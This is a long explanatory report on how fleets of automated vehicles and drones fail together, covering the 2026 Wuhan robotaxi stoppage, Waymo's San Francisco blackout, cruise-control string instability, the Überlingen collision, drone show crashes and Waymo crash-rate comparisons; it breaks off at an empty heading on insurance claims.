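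The cause is still not public. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a broken link between the cars and Baidu's central computers was more likely than a fault in the driving software. The 凤凰网 article states as fact that a lost link triggered the stops, but cites no official finding. Wuhan's transport bureau promised on 2 April to publish the results of its investigation, but in July The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026) reported that neither Baidu nor the government had disclosed details. Baidu had still given no explanation by September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

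If Zhu is right, the stoppage was a simultaneous failure that human drivers would have avoided, because a taxi driver whose phone loses its signal keeps driving. The rear-end collisions are harder to attribute to automation alone, because a more attentive driver behind might also have prevented them.

The regulators' response covered the whole industry. On 14 April three ministries ordered local authorities to conduct safety checks nationwide (CGTN, 2026). They also stopped issuing new permits, so companies could not add robotaxis, begin new tests or expand to another city, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). The review ended in late June, and some cities began issuing permits again. Baidu's cars returned to Wuhan in July, some with safety drivers, and by August passengers could book rides in a few outlying districts.

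China published its first mandatory safety standard for level 3 and level 4 systems on 30 July. It takes effect in July 2027 and specifies when and how a car must carry out a safe stop, according to Internet Info Agency's *China Issues First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026). According to the 凤凰网 article, the June draft required cars to respond reasonably on their own when the link is unstable or remote assistance fails. This requirement directly addresses the suspected cause in Wuhan.

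*Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide, lists a local rule in Shanghai that requires staff to reach an immobilised driverless car within 15 minutes. A small team can do that for one car, but 100 cars scattered over a city would need close to 100 crews.

### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

Waymo's cars had blocked streets in San Francisco three months earlier, even though their link to the company was mostly working. Fortune (2025) reported that on 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the electricity company's customers in the city. Many traffic lights went dark.

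Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns to cross. Sometimes a car also sends a request to remote staff to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer. Waymo introduced this check as a precaution during its early deployment, according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but the requests came in faster than staff could answer them.

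Waymo (2026) gave the timeline in a January filing to California's Public Utilities Commission. The company detected the first dark signals at about noon, and its cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 5 p.m., around sunset, requests rose far above normal and answers slowed, and some cars waited at junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m., told cars to park or return to their depots, and resumed service in most areas the next day.

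Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the blacked-out area. They had 1,593 stoppages, which the regulator defines as stops of at least two minutes in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and people retrieved the other cars. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency crews had moved by hand.

The figure of 1,593 is a rough measure of the disruption. Waymo says it includes stops caused by ordinary congestion, and that nobody can be sure a car needed help without reviewing each stop. But the figure leaves out every stop shorter than two minutes, and a car stopped in a junction for 90 seconds can block four streets. The judge had asked how long the stoppages lasted, but the filing gives neither an average nor a maximum.

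Human drivers also struggled with the dark signals, and police had to direct traffic at some junctions. But each driver could decide when to cross without asking anybody. The robotaxis sent their doubtful cases to one group of staff, so a car could wait much longer than the moment it took to answer its request.

### How a backlog forms

Suppose a hypothetical fleet has 1,000 cars and 60 staff who answer their requests for help. Each request takes five minutes, so the staff can handle 720 an hour. On a normal day, each car needs help once every three hours of driving. This produces about 333 requests an hour, and staff answer most of them immediately.

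Then a blackout makes every car need help after every ten minutes of driving. If staff could answer instantly, the cars would send 6,000 requests an hour. But a waiting car does not send another request, so the queue stops growing once most of the fleet is in it. Staff release 12 cars a minute, so they need 83 minutes to get through all 1,000. In that time, each car drives for ten minutes and stands still for 73.

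In general, when staff are busy all the time,

Time stopped = *N*/*C* − *D*

where *N* is the number of cars, *C* is the number of requests staff can clear per hour, and *D* is how long a car drives before it needs help again, in hours.

| Driving time between requests | Time stopped per request | Cars moving | Cars stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | About 5 minutes | 973 | 27 |
| 1 hour | 23 minutes | 720 | 280 |
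| 30 minutes | 53 minutes | 360 | 640 |
| 10 minutes | 73 minutes | 120 | 880 |

Staff can keep up as long as each car drives for about 80 minutes or more between requests. If cars need help more often than that, the number standing still rises quickly. Even with 120 staff instead of 60, each car in the blackout would stop for 32 minutes at a time, and 760 cars would be standing still at any moment. Answering every request immediately would take more than 330 staff. For comparison, Tandon and colleagues cite a team of 70 remote operators on duty at any one time.

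Reducing the number of requests works better, because the cars are all sending nearly the same one. Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives its cars more context, so they send requests less often. It has also set up an alert for a sudden rise in requests about dead signals, so that it can respond sooner than it did in December. If marking the region raised the driving time between requests in the example from ten minutes to two hours, the original 60 staff would be enough. The drawback is that the cars cross more junctions without checking with a person, including some where a person would have told them to wait.

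Real backlogs can be worse than the formula predicts. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society observed that photographs from San Francisco showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Staff may then have to free one particular car before the others can move, and answering requests in order of arrival wastes time on cars that are boxed in. Tech Brew reported that the mobile network was down during the blackout, which would have slowed responses further.

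### A review of stops that went wrong

*When Stopping Fails* collects 11 documented problems with automated vehicles in the United States. In one, a robotaxi stopped in the road near the scene of a mass shooting in Austin, Texas, in 2026. It blocked an ambulance crew until emergency workers moved it by hand. The shooting killed three people and sent 14 to hospital. Tandon and colleagues do not estimate the effect of the delay.

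Only two entries describe several cars stopping together for a shared reason. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at once in San Francisco's North Beach and blocked its narrow streets. During severe weather in Austin, several cars pulled over in places where they partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp. Pulling over is the usual advice, but nobody had made sure that the places where the Austin cars stopped had room for a parked car.

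The collection cannot show how often safe stops go wrong. Five of the 11 entries come from one hearing in California's legislature, and some have little to do with stopping, such as a car that police pulled over for driving at night without headlights. Tandon and colleagues also wrongly blame a sudden stop for the extra harm in the Cruise accident. They acknowledge that their list is a small sample and that companies and public bodies report incidents inconsistently.

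They propose that cars should learn to follow gestures and spoken instructions, so that a police officer could wave a stopped car out of the way. One system they cite recognised traffic controllers' gestures almost 97% of the time under controlled conditions. This would help most when a single car is blocking an ambulance. In a stoppage like Wuhan's, officers would have to reach the cars one at a time, some of them on elevated roads. Remote driving, which they also propose, would not work if the cars had stopped because they lost their connection.

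### Aircraft that lose their data link

Aircraft cannot stop safely in the air, and even a drone with rotors can hover only until its battery runs low. Drones therefore need another plan for when they lose the data link to their supervisor.

The operator programs this plan before take-off. Many small drones wait a few seconds in case the link returns, then climb to a set height, fly straight back to where they started and land. Others continue along their planned route, circle for a while, or head for an emergency landing site. Large military drones typically follow a route agreed in advance with air traffic control and broadcast a code so that controllers know the link is lost. A drone that can no longer navigate may have to land at once, or shut off its motors and open a parachute.

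Most of these plans work because the drone can fly without the link. It gets its position from satellite signals and stores its route on board. Human pilots who lose radio contact do much the same, either landing if they can see well enough or continuing along a route controllers can predict.

A plan that works for one drone can fail for a fleet. Suppose 40 delivery drones all use one mobile network, and it goes down. All 40 fly back to a base with four landing pads, and each landing occupies a pad for two minutes. The base can take two drones a minute, so the last would wait about 20 minutes. If each drone has enough battery to hover for ten minutes, about 20 land at the base and the other 20 have to come down wherever they can. The drones may also collide on the way in, since they are converging on one place at the same height with no supervisor to separate them.

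Giving the drones different return heights and landing sites would reduce both dangers. So would letting them finish their deliveries, because the planned routes already keep them apart and bring them home at different times. Returning immediately is often the most cautious choice for a single drone, but it can be the riskiest for the fleet. Operators would not discover the risk to the fleet by switching off one drone's link as a test.

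### How much harm the stoppages did

Wuhan's police reported no injuries from the stoppage there, and Waymo mentions none in its account of the blackout. The World Health Organization estimates that about 1.19 million people die on the world's roads each year, or roughly 270 in the two hours Lu's journey took. If robotaxis prevent even a small share of such deaths, a few evenings of blocked streets could be an acceptable trade-off.

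Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record is approximately* (2026) reports that Li, Baidu's chief executive, put the service's safety record at about ten times that of human drivers in November 2026. Li has an obvious interest in the figure, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also reports a lower crash rate for Waymo's robotaxis. The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) quotes Jack Stilgoe, a professor of science and technology policy at University College London, as saying that driverless cars may be safer on average but can "still go wrong in completely new ways".

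This defence is weak because both cities were lucky in their timing. The Wuhan stoppage happened on an ordinary Tuesday evening. San Francisco had lost power, but its fire crews were not dealing with hundreds of fires. An earthquake could cut the power, overload the mobile network and damage streets within a minute, just as thousands of people needed ambulances. The robotaxis would then be most likely to stop when stopping would do the most harm. Philip Koopman, quoted by LexisNexis, argued after the blackout that regulators should demand proof that companies can handle an earthquake.

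Nobody has the numbers needed to work out how much this changes the balance. Suppose a city's robotaxis prevent two road deaths a year, and a major earthquake strikes once in 50 years. The fleet would save 100 lives between earthquakes, so its stopped cars would have to cause more than 100 deaths in one earthquake to outweigh the benefit, which seems a lot for blocked streets alone. But the lives saved grow roughly in line with the number of cars, while the obstruction grows faster unless the company adds recovery crews at the same rate. A fleet could therefore save lives overall with 800 cars but not with 20,000.

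People block roads in disasters too. During the Los Angeles fires of January 2025, drivers fleeing Pacific Palisades abandoned so many cars that a bulldozer had to push them aside for the fire engines. A robotaxi company could do better in an evacuation by ordering every car off the main roads before traffic builds up. Waymo did something similar in San Francisco when it told its fleet to park and then brought the cars back in waves. This was possible because Waymo was still in contact with its cars, unlike Baidu, if the suspected cause is right.

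## Crashes caused by automated vehicles reacting to one another

In an interaction failure, automated vehicles react to one another, and their reactions cause the accident. This differs from the danger of a robotaxi stopped in a live lane, where the drivers behind it may not react in time.

### Braking that grows along a line of cars

A car with adaptive cruise control follows the car ahead at a set time gap, such as one second. If the leading car slows slightly, the car behind takes a moment to detect the change, and the gap shrinks. The second car then has to go slower than the leader for a while to restore the gap. The third car responds to this larger slowdown and slows even more.

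A line of cars is string stable if a disturbance does not grow as it passes from one car to the next. Engineers express this as a condition on the ratio *H*:

*H* = (size of a car's speed change) / (size of the speed change of the car ahead) ≤ 1

The condition has to hold for slow changes in speed as well as quick ones. If *H* is 1.1, each car slows 10% more than the one ahead, and a test of one car following another would show only that 10% overshoot. In a longer line, if the lead car slows by 1 m/s, the tenth follower slows by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6 m/s, and the twentieth by 6.7 m/s. The 36th would have to slow by about 31 m/s, enough to stop it from 110 km/h. A car hits the one ahead if it has to slow more sharply than its brakes and gap allow.

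Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, tested seven 2018 models from two makes. They drove each one behind a lead car whose speed they varied, and fitted an equation to its response:

acceleration = *k*₁ × (gap − standstill gap − *T* × own speed) + *k*₂ × (speed of car ahead − own speed)

*T* is the time gap the car tries to keep, *k*₁ is how strongly it corrects a wrong gap, and *k*₂ is how strongly it corrects a difference in speed. The researchers also allowed for a sensor delay of up to about a second. Without the delay, which usually makes matters worse, the equation gives a string-stable line only if

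*k*₁*T*² + 2*k*₂*T* ≥ 2

With the fitted values, the left side is between 0.3 and 0.9, depending on the car and whether the driver has chosen the shortest or longest gap. All seven cars therefore fail at both settings. Gunter and colleagues, who included the delay, got the same result.

Seven identical cars then followed a leader travelling at 50 mph, all at the shortest gap setting. The leader slowed to 44 mph. Each follower braked harder than the one ahead, and the seventh slowed by about 25 mph, so the disturbance grew by an average of 23% per car. The last car's speed fell below the minimum for its cruise control, which switched off and left the driver in charge. A fully automated car would have no driver to take over, but it would presumably be able to brake to a standstill.

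Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019), in *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, found that a 2015 electric car was string unstable but that moderately long lines of these cars could still damp some disturbances. This may be because the effect depends on how quickly the speed changes. If we again ignore the delay, the equation predicts that the car in the eight-vehicle test amplifies speed changes that take more than about 23 seconds per cycle and damps quicker ones. A short test with sharp braking could therefore miss the instability.

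Leaving more room between cars helps. If that car's other settings stayed the same, it would need a time gap of about 2.5 seconds instead of 0.8 to satisfy the condition, but then fewer cars would fit on the road.

More recent work supports the view that instability comes from the design of automated systems rather than from automation itself. *SSP-DMGTimeNet* (2026), a paper on predicting how lines of vehicles move, cites road tests in which some production systems amplified disturbances, and other tests in which suitably controlled automated vehicles suppressed stop-and-go waves. In *Experimentally-Driven Analysis of Stability in Connected Vehicle Platooning* (2025), each vehicle used information from two vehicles ahead. Its response to each must be no more than half as large as that vehicle's own change, so that the combined response does not amplify the disturbance. A line of four vehicles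 met this condition, but that is a short line, and a radio link failure can affect all the vehicles that depend on the link.

Steering errors can grow in the same way. Li, Darbha and Zhou point out in *Lateral String Stability for Vehicle Platoons* (2026) that this matters more as automated vehicles come to rely on their own sensors instead of maps. In a dense line, each vehicle blocks much of the next one's view of the road, so if one drifts towards the edge, the one behind may follow it.

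### Are human drivers better at this?

Human drivers also cause traffic jams that have no obvious trigger. But *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in the Chinese city of Hefei in which 25 human drivers followed one another at about 39 km/h, and small slowdowns died out along the line instead of growing into a wave of braking. When the researchers simulated a line of cars using cruise control, with settings taken from the earlier American tests, six bands of slow traffic formed and grew.

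Their explanation is that above a certain speed, many drivers leave much more room than a fixed time gap would require, so a small slowdown uses up some of the spare room before anyone has to brake hard. Drivers also differ, so their errors are less likely to coincide.

The comparison is between real drivers and simulated cars, because nobody has recorded a comparable line of cars using cruise control in everyday traffic. It also shows only one selected run at one moderate speed. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that earlier experiments on circular tracks found small fluctuations could grow into stop-and-go waves. Gunter and colleagues caution that commercial cruise control might still amplify disturbances less than human drivers do. There is good evidence that a line of identical automated cars can perform badly, but weaker evidence that it usually performs worse than human drivers.

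### How TCAS coordinates a climb with a descent

The two delivery drones that met head-on collided because both climbed. Airliners avoid this with the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), in which the computers on the two aircraft agree on opposite manoeuvres. FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, an accident case study by the American aviation regulator, describes the sequence at heights above 20,000 feet:

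1. TCAS sends a radio query to nearby aircraft. A transponder on each one replies with its height, which it gets from air pressure. The time the reply takes gives the distance.
2. From a series of replies, the computer estimates how soon the two aircraft will be at their closest.
3. At 48 seconds, it warns the pilots of traffic. They should look for the other aircraft but not manoeuvre yet.
4. At 35 seconds, it orders a climb or a descent. The two computers exchange their choices by radio, so that one crew climbs while the other descends.
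5. The pilots have five seconds to reach a climb or descent rate of 1,500 feet per minute, without asking air traffic control. TCAS can later order a faster manoeuvre or reverse its order.

If both computers choose "climb" at the same moment, the aircraft with the higher identification number switches to a descent. The drones had no such way to resolve the conflict.

The coordination works only if both aircraft have the right equipment and both crews obey.

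### Induced collisions and the risk ratio

An induced collision is one that would not have happened if a safety system had not acted. For example, two aircraft might be about to pass safely at different heights when one transmits the wrong height. TCAS could then direct the other to descend into its path.

Real collisions are too rare to measure this, so analysts simulate large numbers of encounters twice, with the system and without it. They usually count near-collisions, in which aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The risk ratio is

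Risk ratio = (near-collisions with the system) / (near-collisions without it)

A risk ratio below 1 means that the system reduces overall risk. Suppose there are 1,000 near-collisions without the system. With it, 80 of these still happen, and it causes 20 new ones in encounters that would have been safe. The risk ratio is (80 + 20)/1,000, or 0.10.

Suppose a redesigned system leaves 40 near-collisions unresolved but induces 50. The ratio improves to 0.09, yet the system now causes more than half of the remaining near-collisions. Because the ratio combines near-collisions the system induced with those it failed to resolve, analysts need to report the induced ones separately.

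### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev and a DHL cargo Boeing were flying on crossing paths at 36,000 feet near Lake Constance. Both had the collision-avoidance system TCAS. They collided above the German town of Überlingen, and all 71 people on board the two aircraft died.

One controller in Zurich was handling the whole airspace from a single workstation while guiding a late arrival on another screen about three metres away. Maintenance work had disabled the visual conflict warning and the main telephone system. A controller in Karlsruhe, Germany, saw the danger and called Zurich three times without getting through. According to the official German report, BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the Zurich controller noticed the conflict too late to guarantee the required separation.

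| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 43 | Controller orders a descent | |
| 36 | TCAS orders a climb | TCAS orders a descent |
| 29 | Controller repeats the order to descend | |
| 22 | | TCAS orders a faster descent |
| 13 | | Crew reports its TCAS descent by radio |
| 8 | TCAS orders a faster climb | |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

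The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that TCAS was ordering a climb, but the commander replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller missed the Boeing crew's radio message because he was handling the late arrival at the other screen.

If both crews had obeyed TCAS, the aircraft would have moved apart. They would probably also have missed each other if neither aircraft had carried TCAS, because the Boeing would not have been ordered to descend. Assuming the Tupolev descended as it did, the Boeing would have been about 1,100 feet above it when their paths crossed. By this reasoning, Überlingen was an induced collision, even though TCAS gave both crews compatible orders.

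Each crew was following its own training. The Tupolev's flight manual gave priority to air traffic control and described TCAS as an additional instrument, while the Boeing operator's manual clearly required pilots to follow TCAS. The German investigators blamed incomplete and partly contradictory international rules, and concluded that a TCAS order must have the highest priority.

The Überlingen collision suggests that a human and a machine should not both give orders unless everyone knows in advance which to follow. It is poor evidence that automatic collision avoidance is dangerous by itself, because two aircraft that carried out TCAS orders automatically would almost certainly have avoided the collision. A fully automated system could have a similar conflict between a central traffic computer and the avoidance software on each aircraft.

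### Drone shows: one plan for hundreds of aircraft

In a drone show, a computer loads coordinated, timed routes onto hundreds of small aircraft. One pilot supervises them all and is responsible for intervening, so the automation is supervised. Drone shows are useful evidence because the aircraft fly close together under shared commands, and some shows have gone badly wrong.

*Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025), by Australia's transport accident investigator, the ATSB, describes a drone show at Melbourne's Docklands on 14 July 2023. The 500 drones were to fly about 1.5 metres apart. They had no sensors to detect one another, and relied on each drone being in the right place at the right time to avoid collisions. A ground station sent them all corrections that made their satellite positioning accurate to within centimetres.

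Fifteen seconds after the first drone took off, 45 drones were out of position. The swarm still set off automatically for the show area over the harbour, where the wind reached 18.5 m/s, well above the drones' limit of 8 m/s. Some drones in the upper layers dropped into the layers below and collided with others.

About 93 seconds after starting the launch, the pilot ordered every connected drone to hold its position. The motors did not have enough power to do so in that wind, and most of the drones sank into the water. Ordering the whole swarm to return would probably have caused more collisions, because the drones could not avoid each other on the way. The show lost 427 of its 500 drones.

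Drones at a show in Orlando, Florida, on 21 December 2024 collided in calm, clear weather as they moved into their first formation. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, the crew had not sent the file with the final flight paths, the whole show was rotated by 7°, and the drones rose unevenly before the collisions. One drone flew towards the audience and hit a child in the face and chest, causing serious injuries. The pilot let the remaining drones finish because stopping the show seemed more dangerous.

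| | Melbourne, 2023 | Orlando, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | Wind more than twice the drones' limit | No apparent part |
| Software | Displayed the wind speed but gave no alert | Did not prevent a launch without the final flight paths |
| Human error | Crew did not measure the wind at show height and did not know about the wind display | Crew left out the file, misaligned the show and set its safety boundary wrongly |

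The entries for Orlando are provisional because the NTSB's preliminary report does not state a cause. The missing flight paths are a likelier cause of the collisions than the rotation of the show. The rotation brought the show closer to the audience, and would have shifted a drone that was 100 metres from the centre by about 12 metres. But it left every drone at the same distance from its neighbours, so it could not have caused the collisions by itself.

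In Melbourne, the wind was too strong for the drones, but people had several chances to keep them on the ground. The pilot remarked before launch that the wind would be stronger higher up. The operator's wind plan allowed for a test with a single drone, but neither pilot knew about that option. The client also wanted the show to go ahead, and the pilot was doing some of the copilot's work. Both pilots told investigators that they would have ended the show if they had noticed the reading on the wind display. An automatic alert, or software that kept the drones in the launch area when the wind was above the limit, might have saved most of them.

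A third show failed in Sydney on 25 May 2026, with the loss of 89 drones but no injuries, and the ATSB opened an investigation. The operator told LBC that "compromised positional accuracy" had caused drones to begin emergency landings. *A Mass Drone Failure in Australia Actually Shows How They Work* (2026) reports that radio interference was blamed.

### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems are bound to have serious accidents, however carefully people run them. These systems are complex, so failures can combine in ways that nobody foresaw and that operators cannot understand at the time. They are also tightly coupled, so each step follows quickly from the last, with little slack in which to stop a failure from spreading. Drones flying 1.5 metres apart are tightly coupled because they cannot wait for a fault to be fixed,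 whereas a post office is loosely coupled because letters can wait while somebody repairs the sorting machine.

Perrow also warned that safety devices add complexity and can contribute to accidents. The Überlingen collision fits this well. A late arrival, a disabled warning, a telephone fault and two conflicting manuals combined within minutes, and the collision avoidance system directed one aircraft to descend while the other was also descending.

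Critics of Perrow's theory point to organisations that run complex, tightly coupled systems with few serious accidents. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin studied such "high-reliability organisations", including aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They attributed the good safety records to constant training, overlapping checks and a willingness to let junior staff stop an operation. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins argued that even the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, Perrow's main example, had more ordinary causes in poor management.

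The theory is also hard to test. There is no agreed measure of complexity or coupling, so it is easy to decide after an accident that the system had too much of both. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two schools of thought using close calls with American nuclear weapons. He found so many near-disasters that the evidence mostly supported Perrow, although no weapon had ever gone off by accident, which seemed to favour the critics.

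For automated vehicles, the idea of tight coupling is more convincing than the claim that accidents are inevitable. Melbourne's drones were tightly coupled, but the wind was easy to understand, and one test flight would probably have prevented the loss. Even at Überlingen, the Swiss air traffic company had for years tolerated one controller working alone at night while the other rested. Coupling explains why these mistakes were so hard to correct once the aircraft were in the air. Engineers can also reduce it, for example by lengthening the time gap between cars.

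### If every aircraft had the same false position

No collision between fully automated vehicles caused by their reactions to one another, or by shared false position data, is known to have killed large numbers of people. The mid-air collision over Überlingen killed 71, but both aircraft had pilots, and one crew followed a human controller's instructions. A 2021 metro collision in Kuala Lumpur, which injured more than 200 people, also involved a human operator, as an automated train collided with an empty train that a driver was moving by hand. The absence of such a case is weak evidence of safety, because airliners still have pilots and driverless trains run on separate tracks under central signalling.

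A thought experiment can at least show what such a failure might look like. Suppose that all air traffic is fully automated and that every aircraft gets its horizontal position from satellites. A fault then shifts every reported position 2 km to the east. Each aircraft corrects for the apparent error and ends up flying 2 km west of its planned route.

It may seem that aircraft would start colliding all over the sky. But if two aircraft are really at *x*₁ and *x*₂, and both positions have the same error *d*, the distance the computers calculate between them is

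(*x*₁ + *d*) − (*x*₂ + *d*) = *x*₁ − *x*₂

The error cancels, as the rotation did in Orlando. The danger comes from anything that does not share it.

| Encounter | Error in the calculated position of one relative to the other | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Two aircraft with the false offset | None | They pass as planned |
| An aircraft with the offset and one without | 2 km | They may collide if the plan left less than 2 km between them |
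| An aircraft and a mountain or mast | 2 km | The aircraft may hit it |
| An aircraft and a runway | 2 km | The aircraft comes down beside the airport |

Controllers usually keep cruising airliners at the same height at least 9 km apart, so a position error of 2 km would still leave 7 km between an affected aircraft and an unaffected one. An error of 10 km could eliminate that separation. Aircraft at different heights would stay apart in either case, because they measure height by air pressure.

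TCAS would also still work between aircraft. It measures distance from the timing of radio replies, so a false satellite position would not affect it. However, TCAS cannot detect mountains, and modern terrain warning systems would have the same 2 km error because they compare the aircraft's satellite position with a stored map. A radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground directly, would still give a warning, but perhaps too late.

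The worst danger would be near airports. An aircraft that relied on satellites alone to land could crash in a suburb, and another might crash two minutes later. Because the crashes would happen one after another, someone could stop the landings after the first. But aircraft already in the air would eventually run low on fuel and need another way to find a runway. Airliners that land in fog today follow radio beams from the runway, which a satellite error would not affect.

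Mid-air collisions between cruising aircraft are more likely when a fault shifts each aircraft's reported position differently than when the whole fleet shares a constant offset. If one aircraft's reported position is 2 km too far east and another's is 2 km too far west, the system can be wrong about their separation by 4 km.

On a clear day, a pilot looking out during the approach would see that the runway was well off to one side and could abandon the landing without understanding satellite navigation. At 36,000 feet, the pilot would probably not notice a 2 km shift, which is hard to see from that height and impossible to see above cloud. In mountains, looking out would help by day but not in cloud or darkness.

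Looking out is also a poor defence against other aircraft. Two airliners approaching head-on, each at 900 km/h, close the last 10 km in 20 seconds. According to RVS's *Tu154M and B757, midair collision, near Überlingen, Lake Constance, Germany, July 2002*, the crews saw each other on a clear night and still collided. The controller had also told the Tupolev crew to look right, while the Boeing was coming from the left. KVIA reports that the NTSB partly attributed the Washington collision of January 2025, which killed 67 people, to "overreliance" on pilots looking out.

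A pilot in cruise would have a better chance of finding the error by comparing the satellite position with a ground beacon, or by asking a controller what the radar showed. The ATSB made a similar check in its Melbourne investigation when it considered whether somebody had fed the drones false positions. It compared the positions on the control computer with footage from cameras around the harbour. The positions matched, so it ruled out false positions. Software could continuously compare satellite positions with radar if the designers of a fully automated system had kept the radar.

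## Crash records of automated and human operators compared

No fully automated airliners carry passengers, so engineers can only reason about how a fleet of them would fail. Driverless cars, however, have driven far enough for researchers to compare their crashes with those of human drivers. Most of the useful evidence concerns Waymo, because other American operators publish little or nothing about how far their cars drive.

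### Waymo's figures to June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares the number of crashes these cars had with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The counts in the table were calculated from the percentages and differences Waymo publishes.

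| Outcome of the crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | About 58 | About 3 | −95% |
| Any injury | About 1,024 | About 183 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | About 437 | About 80 | −82% |

The figures include every crash in which something hit a moving or waiting Waymo, whoever was to blame. The 95% reduction is based on only about three crashes, so luck could have shifted it. If the human figure is right, the true reduction is probably between 85% and 99%. The crash count could also rise, because Waymo lists a crash's severity as unknown until it obtains the police report.

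### How Waymo builds its benchmark

1. Waymo takes police-recorded crashes and estimates of miles driven for the counties where it operates. It keeps passenger vehicles on ordinary streets and leaves out freeways, where its own cars have driven too little to compare.
2. It counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. The average police-recorded crash involves 1.8 vehicles, while a fleet counts each of its own cars that crashes. Anyone who compared the fleet's figure with human crashes per mile would make the fleet look almost twice as bad as it is.
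3. It raises the human total for injury crashes, because people do not report about 32% of them to the police. It makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbags.
4. It gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense areas with more crashes.

The third step makes a moderate difference. Without it, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

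The reduction in injury crashes that Waymo reports also varies between cities, mostly because the human benchmark varies. Waymo's cars have 0.56 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 0.67 in San Francisco, while the human benchmark is 1.95 in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo therefore reports a 71% reduction in Phoenix and a 90% reduction in San Francisco, even though its cars have slightly more injury crashes per mile in San Francisco.

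Crashes are more frequent late at night, but Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day because nobody publishes human mileage by the hour. None of its five cities gets much snow. The human benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars, so it is an easier standard to meet than the careful and competent driver in British law. Waymo says it cannot calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

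The comparison excludes crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo, so it misses some of the harm a Waymo can cause. For example, if a Waymo stops dead in its lane and the driver behind swerves into a lamp post, the crash is not counted. Police statistics would also leave out a human driver who did the same thing, so the comparison is fair, but it omits this kind of harm for both.

### A check by outside researchers

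*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is the most thorough outside check. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, supported it. Robotaxi companies had to report scrapes that no ordinary driver would report to the police, so Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger read the reports one at a time to account for the difference.

Researchers began with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024 and merged duplicates to get 977 incidents, then removed those that happened off public roads, under manual control or without a real collision. For each of the remaining 736, they asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no famous name. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes, 64 of which involved Waymos with nobody driving.

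Those Waymos had covered about 50 million miles, so their rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 police-recorded crashes per million miles, which makes Waymo's rate 68% lower. Waymo's rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower.

This method's weak point is the researchers' judgment about what a reasonable person would report. Their data allow a rough test of that judgment, since the police were involved in 16% of the incidents they had judged too minor. If 16% of the 308 Waymo incidents they excluded belonged in the count, Waymo's rate would rise to about 2.3 per million miles, still 44% below the human rate.

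Teoh and colleagues found that human drivers had 1.49 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's human benchmark, which adds unreported crashes and gives dense districts more weight, is 3.77. The researchers also found a lower rate for Waymo's cars than the company did, 0.28 against 0.67, partly because they excluded minor complaints of pain. The crash rates in the two analyses therefore differ by a factor of about 2.5, but in both, the human rate is between five and six times the robotaxi rate.

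The results for individual cities are less consistent. Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles, 35% lower in San Francisco and 3% higher in Austin, where it had only two crashes. The human rate for San Francisco covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo's cars mostly stayed in the city, so the 35% figure may understate Waymo's advantage there.

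Of the 64 Waymos that crashed, 31 were empty. An empty car has nobody inside to hurt, which is a benefit, but it also transports nobody. If half of a robotaxi's miles are empty and each passenger would otherwise have driven a private car the same distance, the fleet drives two miles for every mile it replaces, and an 82% reduction per mile becomes a 64% reduction per journey.

The check is not fully independent of Waymo. The researchers used mileage that Waymo publishes and crash descriptions that the companies wrote, and Teoh and Kidd had earlier written guidelines for such studies with Waymo staff. The researchers limit their conclusion to the cars, places and years they examined. IIHS president David Harkey likewise described the cars as safer "on a limited scale".

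Neither analysis shows whether Waymo's cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes of driverless cars in the period they studied. Human drivers in their data were involved in one fatal crash per 45 million miles, or about six over the distance Waymo has now driven. If Waymo's true rate were half as high, its cars would average three over that distance. But at the human rate, there would still be three or fewer about 15% of the time by chance. Waymo says it has driven too few miles to test for a difference in deaths.

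### Insurance claims

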